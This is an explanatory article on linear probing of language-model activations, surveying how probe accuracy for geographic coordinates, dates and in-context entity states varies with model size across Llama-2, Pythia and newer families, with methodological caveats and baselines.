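# Model size and how accurately probes recover places, dates and entity states from language models

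## How a linear probe measures what a language model encodes about the world

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers train it on hundreds of billions or even trillions of these pieces, without separately giving it a map or a calendar. Researchers can still recover a city's latitude or the year a person died from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes the name. They do this with a probe, a small and usually linear decoder that they train to predict a labelled property from the activations while the model itself stays fixed. Within a family of models built to one design, probes are usually more accurate on larger models. This may or may not mean that the larger models have a better internal picture of the world. The pattern matters in practice because some safety tools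 read a model's activations, and their builders need to know whether these tools will improve as models grow.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from a token with information from the tokens before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. The vector after a given layer is called the hidden state, or residual stream activation. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

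A model's width, d, is the number of entries in its hidden state, and it is the same at every layer. Depth is the number of layers. Because models differ in depth, researchers often give a layer's position as a fraction of the total, called its relative depth. For example, layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### From "Caspian Sea" to a latitude and a longitude

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They collected 39,585 place names with coordinates from DBpedia, a database built on Wikipedia, and dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, which left names such as "Caspian Sea".

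They ran each name through the model, in some experiments after a short prompt, and saved the hidden state at the name's last token after every layer. The last token is the natural choice because a hidden state can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the state at "Caspian" can't reflect the word "Sea" that follows it. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each name produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

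Each layer then gets its own probe. Stacking one layer's vectors for n names gives a matrix A with n rows and d columns. A second matrix Y holds the right answers, with one row per name and a column each for latitude and longitude; the Caspian Sea's row reads roughly 42 and 51. (For dates, Y has one column.) The probe is a matrix of weights W that should bring AW as close to Y as possible. Ridge regression, the method Gurnee and Tegmark used, picks the W that minimises

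‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions and the second is a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and so

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can then fit coincidences in the training names, such as a direction along which the hidden states barely vary but which happens to line up with longitude for a few dozen towns. Raising λ shrinks the weights, especially along such low-variance directions. If λ is too high, the predictions approach a constant. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training names. For each candidate λ, they predicted the target for each name from a fit to all the others, then kept the λ with the smallest error. Wider models give the probe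 more weights, which can by itself change the probe's score.

To test the probe on a name outside the training set, researchers multiply the name's hidden state by W to get two numbers. They then choose how to score those numbers.

### Scoring a probe

The commonest score is R², the share of variance in the true values that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction, and ȳ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. On new data, the score can be negative if the probe's predictions are less accurate than the mean.

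Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the predicted and true values. Suppose a probe puts every place in the right order from south to north but halves each one's distance from the average latitude. Its rank correlation is 1, but its R² is 0.75. A gap like this suggests that the hidden states encode the layout correctly and that the error comes from converting it into degrees.

Both numbers count errors of the same distance equally everywhere, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500 km miss on the East Coast of the United States is far worse than one in Siberia. They therefore also computed a proximity error, which is the share of entities whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. If the test set had 10,000 names, and the probe placed 300 of them closer to the Caspian Sea's true position than it placed the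 Caspian Sea itself, the error for that name would be 0.03. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 0.5.

These scores mean little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low on its own. One baseline is the score of the same probe trained on a copy of the model with random weights, which is often higher than one would expect. Another is its score when trained on static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. A further check is to scramble the labels, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising, and subtract the resulting score from the real one. The difference is called selectivity. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more flexible probes low selectivity, which is a good part of the case for keeping probes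 linear.

The choice of test items can matter more than any of this. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports on probes that detect malicious requests from the activations of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. On the 4B model, a probe scored 99.6 on test items from the collection that supplied its training data and 29.5 on a different collection of harmful requests. On the 27B model, the scores were 100.0 and 16.5. The larger model's score was slightly higher on familiar data but much lower on unfamiliar data, so anyone who ran only the easier test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of model size. For places and dates, the comparable hard test uses a held-out group, which is a whole country or century that the researchers leave out of the probe's training.

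### Stored facts and entity state

The Caspian Sea's location doesn't change, so a model can learn it during training and store it in its weights. Other facts exist only in the text the model is given. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle about seven boxes. The text first lists what each box holds: Box 0 has an apple, Box 1 a peach, Box 2 a clock and a jar, and so on. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text stops just before stating the contents of Box 1, and the correct continuation is the peach, the watch and the apple.

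General knowledge doesn't help here, because each puzzle puts different objects in different boxes. A changeable fact like this is called an entity state. Its simplest part is binding, the association of an entity with its attribute within one text, before any object moves.

A probe for entity state is usually a classifier that picks an object or a box, so it is scored by its accuracy compared with that of guessing. The result depends on what the probe looks for and at which token. Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B, a relative of Llama-2 for computer code, at the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached almost 0.9 accuracy on objects that the text had mentioned, where chance is about 0.5. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The hidden state at that token holds the contents of the queried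 box, not of all seven boxes. Probing only for the location of every object would have suggested that the model kept track of very little.

### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that a linear map can extract information from the model, but not whether the model's own later layers use that information. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe after the model, and that the model's actual predictions don't affect the probe's score. Gurnee and Tegmark give the same warning about their own results.

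The philosopher Cameron Yetman uses a street map of Toronto to distinguish carrying information from representing something. The map carries information about the streets and about which ink the printing factory had in stock, but it represents only the streets, because its owner uses only the information about them. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A probe score is evidence about the first condition. Testing the other three requires an intervention, in which someone alters the hidden state and observes the output.

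Interventions have given mixed results on whether models use the information that probes decode. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could decode how deeply nested each position was with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the decoded direction did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. This shows that a probe can decode a variable from a direction the network doesn't need for the task, although further tests suggested that the nesting information does contribute to where attention goes.

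Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model, which was trained on ordinary text, a sentence about when a famous work was written, cut off after the "19" of the year. Setting the neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted. This is better evidence than any R² that the model uses the date information, although the experiment covered only one neuron and three works.

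A model's hidden state can also contain the correct information when the model gives a wrong answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models, from 410M to 14B parameters, a list of eight random pairings of entities and tasks, then asked about one of them. On the trials that a model got wrong, a probe still picked the right task about 32% of the time across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. They then shifted the hidden state towards whichever task the probe had decoded, without using the right answer. In a version with six pairings, this raised accuracy on all eight models they tried, by 0.168 on average. The shift sometimes made correct answers wrong, and in a separate run on four small models outside the Pythia family, with the layer fixed in advance, it corrected at most 19% of errors.

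A probe can recover the right answer from a hidden state when the model answers wrongly, even if no information about the answer was lost between the hidden state and the output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1, let the hidden state equal Z, and let the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The score for answer 0 is always higher, so the model always picks 0 and is wrong when Z is 1. A probe on the hidden state is right in each of those cases. The second score also reveals Z exactly, but the model's rule of picking the highest score doesn't make good use of that information.

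Inspecting a probe's weights also cannot establish which features drive the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe into simpler features and switches groups of them off. Switching off features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features that best matched the probe's direction.

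### What "size" stands for

Model size usually means parameter count, the number of trained weights. Developers cannot raise it without changing something else, and the table lists the main properties that may change with it in the two model families that matter most here. The research group EleutherAI built the first family, Pythia, for comparisons across sizes. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for models from 70M upwards, and EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* adds the two smallest models and the exact totals. For Llama-2, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives parameters and training tokens, and *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) gives widths and depths. Those dimensions match two configuration files on Hugging Face, *Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json* and *Platypus2-70B / config.json*, the second of which is for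 a model derived from Llama-2-70B.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters outside the embeddings | Width d | Depth | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 14.1M | 1.2M | 128 | 6 | 300B |
| Pythia-31M | 30.5M | 4.7M | 256 | 6 | 300B |
| Pythia-70M | 70.4M | 18.9M | 512 | 6 | 300B |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 85.1M | 768 | 12 | 300B |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 302M | 1,024 | 24 | 300B |
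| Pythia-1B | 1.01B | 806M | 2,048 | 16 | 300B |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.41B | 1.21B | 2,048 | 24 | 300B |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.78B | 2.52B | 2,560 | 32 | 300B |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.86B | 6.44B | 4,096 | 32 | 300B |
| Pythia-12B | 11.8B | 11.3B | 5,120 | 36 | 300B |
| Llama-2-7B | 7B | not listed | 4,096 | 32 | 2T |
| Llama-2-13B | 13B | not listed | 5,120 | 40 | 2T |
| Llama-2-70B | 70B | not listed | 8,192 | 80 | 2T |

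The embeddings are the matrices that turn tokens into vectors at the start and hidden states into token scores at the end. In Pythia-14M they hold more than nine tenths of the parameters, leaving very few for the layers in between. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring model size, for most purposes, by the number of parameters outside the embeddings.

Width and depth usually increase together, so comparing a small model with a large one cannot separate their effects. Some models of adjacent size in the Pythia family allow a clearer comparison. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth, while the 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same depth but differ in width. The 1B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has eight fewer layers. Other training and design settings also vary with size. The learning rate, which governs how far each training step shifts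 the weights, falls from 0.001 in the smallest Pythia models to 0.00012 in the two largest. In Llama-2, the 70B model has half the learning rate of the 7B and 13B models and also uses a more efficient form of attention.

Models within each family train on nearly the same text. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, though the 14M and 31M models exist only in a version trained on text with near-duplicates removed. The amount of training text differs between the families by a factor of almost seven. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B have the same width and depth and nearly the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain why Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes do much better on the Llama model. They suspect the cause is its larger training corpus.

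## Places and dates: probe accuracy by model size

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets. The first covers places around the world, and two more cover the United States and New York City, to test whether the method still works at the scale of a country and a single city. The US dataset includes towns, counties, zip codes, colleges, buildings and natural features. The New York dataset comes from the city government's data on points of interest, so it includes many schools, churches, bridges and public housing sites, most of them fairly obscure.

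The other three datasets concern time. One contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, limited to the 350 most famous from each decade, and the probe predicts the year of death. Another contains songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, each with its creator's name. The last contains New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020, and the probe predicts the date of publication.

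Gurnee and Tegmark split these lists into training and test items, keeping all the buildings of one New York complex, such as a university, on the same side. They did the same with all the works of one artist or author. Otherwise a probe could learn a university's position from one building in the training set and then easily place its other buildings in the test set.

### Llama-2 from 7B to 70B

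They trained probes on every layer of the three Llama-2 models and of six Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B parameters. In both families, probes on larger models were generally more accurate. The table lists their R² scores for linear probes on Llama-2 at a relative depth of 0.6.

| Dataset | Items | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
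| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models improve probe accuracy most on the datasets where probes of the 7B model are least accurate. From 7B to 70B, R² rises by 0.182 on headlines and 0.140 on New York City, but by only 0.030 on world places.

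Part of this is arithmetic, since a score of 0.881 has little room to rise. From the 7B model to the 70B model, the variance that the probe fails to explain falls by 46% for songs, films and books, 42% for headlines and 25% for world places. For New York City it falls by 18%, the smallest share of the six datasets, although the city ranks second by gain in score. The claim that size helps most on hard material therefore holds much better for headlines than for New York.

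A linear probe could in principle exaggerate the effect of size. If small models encoded coordinates in some curved or tangled way, a linear probe would miss them, and the apparent gain in larger models would only be a gain in tidiness. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained a small neural network on the same hidden states:

ŷ = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the hidden state, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the probe nonlinear. The probe had 256 neurons. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, it never beat the linear probe by more than 0.020, and on headlines with the 7B model it did much worse (0.467 against 0.564), probably because it overfitted. Its scores also rise from 7B to 13B to 70B on every dataset, so the rise with size is not a product of the linear probe.

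### What the names alone give away

About a quarter of the world places come with a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote those names in forms like "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe can do well on such a name even if the hidden state only carries over the word "Iowa".

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far spelling alone can go. For each name, Garg counted every run of two to four characters and trained ordinary regression methods to predict the coordinates or date from those counts, with no language model involved. The resulting R² is a floor. Garg then asked what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes cover:

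share = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

For world places the floor is 0.61, so the 70B model's score of 0.911 covers 0.77 of the distance.

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Share covered, 7B | Share covered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
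| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

On five of the six datasets, the probes beat the floor at both model sizes, and the 70B probes beat it by more. The effect of size on headlines looks even bigger when measured against the floor, because spelling alone predicts a headline's date quite well and the 7B probe does little better. Spelling presumably helps because a surname like Obama or Trump narrows down the year.

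On New York City, by contrast, the 7B model scores below the floor, and the 70B model's 0.359 falls inside the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the increase from 0.237 to 0.359 as a hint that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that a larger model might instead make better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings. Garg also repeated the 7B measurement and got 0.218, against the published 0.219, so the discrepancy doesn't come from a different set-up.

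The shares are approximate. A better method of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower every share. The formula also uses a perfect score as its upper limit, which no probe could reach. The New York result doesn't depend on that limit, because its score can be compared directly with the floor.

### Leaving out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more serious objection to their own map. Suppose that for each country the hidden state has one direction, which is active when a place lies in that country, and that it contains no other geography. A linear probe could then predict latitude as

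latitude(x) = Σ_c (average latitude of country c) × m_c(x)

where m_c(x) is 1 if place x is in country c and 0 otherwise. This probe would put Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. Most countries are small compared with the globe, so its R² would still be high. But the model would know only which country each place belongs to, and the probe would have learned the layout of the countries from the labels. Under this scheme, a larger model could also score higher just by knowing the country of more places.

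Testing the probe on a held-out country can expose such a scheme. If the hidden states held only country membership, the probe would have learned no weight for that country and would have no basis for locating its towns. Gurnee and Tegmark held out each country in turn, and did the same for American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured proximity error, for which 0.5 is random and lower is better. Each cell below gives the error when the group was in the training data, followed by the error when it was held out.

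| Dataset | Held-out group | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.068 / 0.156 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.319 / 0.470 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.121 / 0.126 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.141 / 0.152 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
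| News headlines | year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.223 / 0.235 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

The probes do much better than chance on held-out countries and states, so the pure membership explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. However, the error on world places more than doubles. For New York boroughs the probes are close to guessing, which agrees with Garg's result. Accuracy on dates hardly drops when centuries are held out, but this may be an easier test, because time has only one dimension and a held-out century usually has training examples on both sides.

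For world places, the probe's error doesn't fall as the model gets larger. It is 0.071 at both 7B and 70B. On held-out countries, it goes from 0.170 to 0.156 and back up to 0.164, which is no clear trend. For American places, the 70B model has a lower error than the 7B model when the probe has seen other places in the same state, but the two are nearly level on held-out states. For the three kinds of date, the held-out error falls with each increase in model size.

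R² can rise while proximity error stays flat because large mistakes affect R² more. Placing a city on the wrong continent lowers R² a lot, since R² uses squared distance, but the proximity error for that city can't exceed 1. The proximity errors in the table are also averages over countries, so a country with a few dozen names presumably counts as much as one with thousands. When Gurnee and Tegmark averaged over types of place instead, the error on world places fell slightly, from 0.120 to 0.117 to 0.113. The 70B model's map is better than the 7B model's, but only the R² results could support a claim that it is much better, and R² rose by 0.030.

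The held-out test also only partly answers the objection. Predictions for a held-out country tend to lie in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They concede that a hierarchy of membership features could produce the same pattern. For example, if the hidden state marks places as Scandinavian, a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark but not Norway will still put Norwegian towns in the north of Europe, even if the model has no internal map.

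The model might also encode the latitude of cities in one direction and the latitude of lakes in another, and the probe might add the two. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of entity when training the probe. On world places, the error rose modestly, from 0.120 to 0.151 for the 7B model and from 0.113 to 0.147 for the 70B model. The exception was the entertainment data, where the 70B model's error rose from 0.159 to 0.271 when types such as films were held out. The predictions there were still in roughly the right order, but they seem to have been off by a constant, since the dataset's books and films come from different periods.

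### Evidence that the model uses the information

These scores can't show whether the models use the information that the probes recover. To look for evidence of use, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several whose activity follows latitude, longitude or date across all the types of entity in the data. These neurons matter because the model learned them from predicting text, without being trained on coordinates.

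Changing the value of one time neuron shifted the predicted decade of a song, a film and a book. Gurnee and Tegmark also fixed two space neurons and two time neurons at zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the words that became hardest to predict. For one space neuron, a typical case was the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss on that word rose by 1.97, which means its probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been. For the other space neuron, nearly all of the worst cases were in descriptions of climate. For the time neurons, most were titles of albums and singles that followed a release date.

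These are the most extreme examples from a large body of text, so they show what the neurons can affect but give little evidence of how much the model depends on them. All the interventions were on the 7B model, so they don't show whether larger models make more use of the information a probe recovers.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ran interventions at several model sizes, using concepts such as "Paris" rather than coordinates. They added the direction for a concept to the hidden state and measured how much more likely words about Paris became relative to words about Tokyo. When they scaled the added direction to the length of the hidden state, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with size between 0.6B and 14B in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The estimate was +0.31 per doubling of size, with a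 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate rise is still possible. The effect had seemed to grow steadily with size when they used a fixed raw strength, but that strength is a different fraction of the hidden state's length in each model.

### From 14M parameters upwards

Gurnee and Tegmark's smallest model had 160M parameters. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used the same world places but tested models as small as Pythia-14M. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?", saved the hidden state at the last token of the name, and trained a ridge probe on 80% of the places. The wording of the question probably matters little, since Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the location outright made almost no difference, although putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered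 the score.

At each model's best layer, R² was 0.34 at 14M parameters, 0.55 at 160M, 0.68 at 1B and 0.75 at 2.8B. It rose by about 0.20 per tenfold increase in size from 14M to 160M, and by about 0.16 per tenfold from 160M to 2.8B. In Llama-2, it rose by 0.03 from 7B to 70B. The two sets of scores come from different prompts and layers, but the slowdown is too large for those differences to explain. Gains must eventually shrink because R² cannot exceed 1.

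Godey and colleagues found the same rise outside Pythia, in five other families of decoders: GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT. Decoders, which include all the models discussed so far, predict the next token. The rise also appeared in encoders such as BERT, which process a whole text at once in both directions. Multilingual models did slightly worse than others of their size, even though their training text presumably covered more of the world. Godey and colleagues also lengthened each hidden state by repeating its entries, and confirmed that the extra length alone doesn't raise the score.

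Pythia-14M has only 1.2M parameters outside its embeddings and a hidden state of 128 numbers, yet Godey and colleagues describe the maps from even tiny models as visually meaningful, with the continents roughly where they belong. Garg's spelling-only floor is 0.61 on world places, higher than the probe scores for Pythia-14M and Pythia-160M. The comparison somewhat favors Garg's method, which used thousands of spelling features, while Pythia-14M has to fit everything into 128 numbers. Even so, a rough world map from a very small model could be little more than compressed spelling. By 1B parameters, the probe score is above the floor, so spelling alone can no longer account for it.

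### Uneven errors across countries

On the maps from larger Pythia models, places in the Southern Hemisphere seem to move closer to their true positions. One might conclude that size evens out the differences between well-documented and poorly documented parts of the world. Godey and colleagues tested this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Applied to errors, it is

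G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the average squared error for country i and N is the number of countries. (Godey and colleagues print the formula without the 2, which would double every value but leave the trend as it is.) If the probe is equally wrong about every country, G is 0. If nearly all the error falls on one country, G is close to 1.

In the Pythia models, G rises with size, both across countries and across continents. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased and that scale can amplify these discrepancies.

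That conclusion needs some care, because the Gini coefficient (G) measures relative differences. If three countries have errors of 30, 40 and 50 in a small model and 10, 20 and 30 in a large one, the gaps between them are unchanged, yet G doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. Something like this seems to have happened in Pythia. As the models grew, the error fell on every continent, but it fell by a smaller proportion where it had been high, and the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. Whether this counts as more bias depends on whether bias is measured by the gap between errors or by their ratio.

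Probes on Pythia-1B were least accurate for places in Oceania, South Asia and South America. To find out why, Godey and colleagues searched 3.5 million documents from the Pile, Pythia's training text, for country names and found 15 million mentions. Error tended to be smaller for places in countries that were named more often, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not significant. Error was also higher further south, though this link weakened slowly as models grew. The population of a place made no difference, even though populous countries appear more often in the text.

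### Newer models

Gurnee and Tegmark's models date from 2023, and the results for later families are less tidy. The broadest set comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained coordinate probes on 17 models from 0.6B to 72B parameters, including Qwen3, Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi. Every model gave scores well above those from shuffled labels. But there is no visible rise with size:

| Model | R², latitude | R², longitude |
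|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The most likely reason is that the test was small. Wu and colleagues used 45 world cities and trained each probe on about 36 of them, which is very little data for a probe with a thousand or more weights. This explains why Llama-3.1-70B scores far below Llama-2-7B, whose probe was trained on tens of thousands of names. It also makes the scores noisy, as the longitude column shows. The cities are also famous ones, such as Tokyo and Cape Town, which even a 0.6B model has seen many times in training. If larger models improve mostly on obscure places, this list would show little of the gain. It was large enough for Wu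 and colleagues' own question, which was whether the map exists in every model family.

A larger test on the Llama 3 family did find that probe accuracy rose with model size. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, probed for economic statistics instead of coordinates. For each of 3,142 American counties, they gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and trained a linear probe on the last hidden state to predict the number. They did the same for unemployment, income and several other variables, and for the finances of almost 2,000 listed companies. The models were Llama 3 at 1B, 8B and 70B, and the 3.8B Phi-3-mini.

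Accuracy, measured by rank correlation, improved consistently with size. The largest model fit this trend even though Buckmann and colleagues could only run a heavily compressed version, which if anything should have lowered its score. They also kept whole states out of the training data, so their results show that the improvement carried over to new states, unlike the improvement in coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark measured in Llama-2. Economic statistics may be easier to predict in new states because a rural county in Kansas can have a similar unemployment rate to one in Nebraska, even though their longitudes differ.

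### Stated coordinates up to 405B parameters

The largest model in these probe results has 72B parameters. Outsiders can test the leading proprietary models only through their answers, because the developers don't give them access to hidden states. Even with an open model, asking it questions is much easier than probing it.

Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, gave three open models the name and country of a location from Wikipedia and asked for its coordinates. The average error was 215.4 km for Llama-3.3-70B and 216.6 km for Llama-3.1-405B, which has nearly six times as many parameters. Qwen2.5-72B, about the same size as the smaller Llama, was off by 326.1 km on average, so model family mattered far more than size.

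When Masis and O'Connor asked for a bounding box (a rectangle around the place), the centre of the 405B model's box was further off than the 70B model's, at 263.8 km against 221.8 km. But the 405B model's boxes overlapped better with the true ones, with an area score of 0.195 against 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two Llamas also belong to different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

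A model's stated coordinates are a poor guide to the location information in its hidden states. In Buckmann and colleagues' data, probes on the 8B and 70B models beat the models' own written answers by an average of 16 percentage points of rank correlation. The written answers did well on familiar statistics such as population, but on rarer ones they clustered around a few round-looking values. If stated coordinates behave similarly, the 405B model could encode locations more accurately than the 70B model without writing more accurate coordinates.

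The gap between answers and hidden states is wider in the smallest models. The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* presents world maps drawn from models' answers about whether each point on a grid is land or water. The map from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, showed only land, and a recognisable shape only began to form at three times that size. Yet Wu and colleagues could decode the latitude and longitude of cities from Qwen3-0.6B about as well as from models a hundred times larger. The two tasks differ, however, because Wu and colleagues recovered coordinates from a city's name, while the blog post gave models coordinates and asked for a fact about the place.

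Large models also do poorly when asked to name the city at a given pair of coordinates. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 models on this task, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best got 23.0% right. The models usually named the right country, and many wrong answers were more famous cities nearby. Accuracy averaged 14.7% for North America and 2.6% for South Asia, one of the regions where Godey and colleagues' probes had also done badly.

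## Where things are in a text: entity state by model size

Unlike a city's location, the location of a watch in a story changes whenever a character moves it. In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas trained linear probes that decoded such entity states from encoder-decoder models, in which one half of the network reads a text and the other half writes one. Kim and Schuster objected in 2023 that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases, where a probe can be right even if the model has tracked nothing. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) recount this history in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, along with Kim and Schuster's tests of models by their answers instead of by probes. Size alone clearly wasn't enough in those tests, since text-only models failed at every size up to 175 billion parameters, and the first success came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI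 model trained heavily on computer code. In a 2024 follow-up, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal found open models that could do the task at 13 billion parameters, or at 7 billion with four times as much code in their training.

The seven-box puzzle that Tang and colleagues use is a version of Kim and Schuster's boxes task. A probe can score well on this puzzle even if the model keeps no record of any change. The text mentions nine objects. Someone adds the watch, removes the jar and moves the apple, while the other six stay put. If the hidden states held only the first box that the text names for each object, a probe could place the watch and the six unmoved objects correctly and would miss only the apple and the jar. It would score 7 out of 9, or 78%.

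When Ravulapalli and Chadha probed models on the boxes task, their probes recovered the box in the opening description with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the object's current state with only 0.00 to 0.29. So a fair test either scores objects whose state has changed, or leaves out changes and measures only binding.

### Binding probes from 160M to 6.9B parameters

Ravulapalli and Chadha's main experiment measures binding. Each trial lists K pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "nurse: paint" and "clerk: sort". A block of distracting tokens follows, and then the query "The task for nurse is:". The model is right if it scores "paint" higher than any other action word in a fixed pool of 25. The pairs change at random from trial to trial, so the model can't use what it learned about nurses in training.

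Random guessing over the pool would be right 4% of the time. Guessing only among the action words in the list, without tracking which belongs to whom, would be right 1/K of the time for K pairs (0.167 for six, 0.125 for eight). Ravulapalli and Chadha use this stricter baseline throughout.

They trained probes to predict the right action word from the hidden state at the query's last token, in a fixed middle layer. They used Pythia models of five sizes, in copies that EleutherAI saved at intervals during training. They left out the 2.8B model because some of its saved copies had duplicate weights. On the 160M and 410M models, probe accuracy showed no significant trend over training and finished around the 0.167 baseline. On the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, it rose almost steadily to between 0.65 and 0.71, with rank correlations between accuracy and training step of 0.89, 1.00 and 0.96, respectively.

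Accuracy seems to jump at a threshold somewhere between 410M and 1B parameters. Above that threshold, a nearly sevenfold increase in parameters changed the final accuracy by at most 0.06. Godey and colleagues found no such jump when they probed for places over the same range of sizes.

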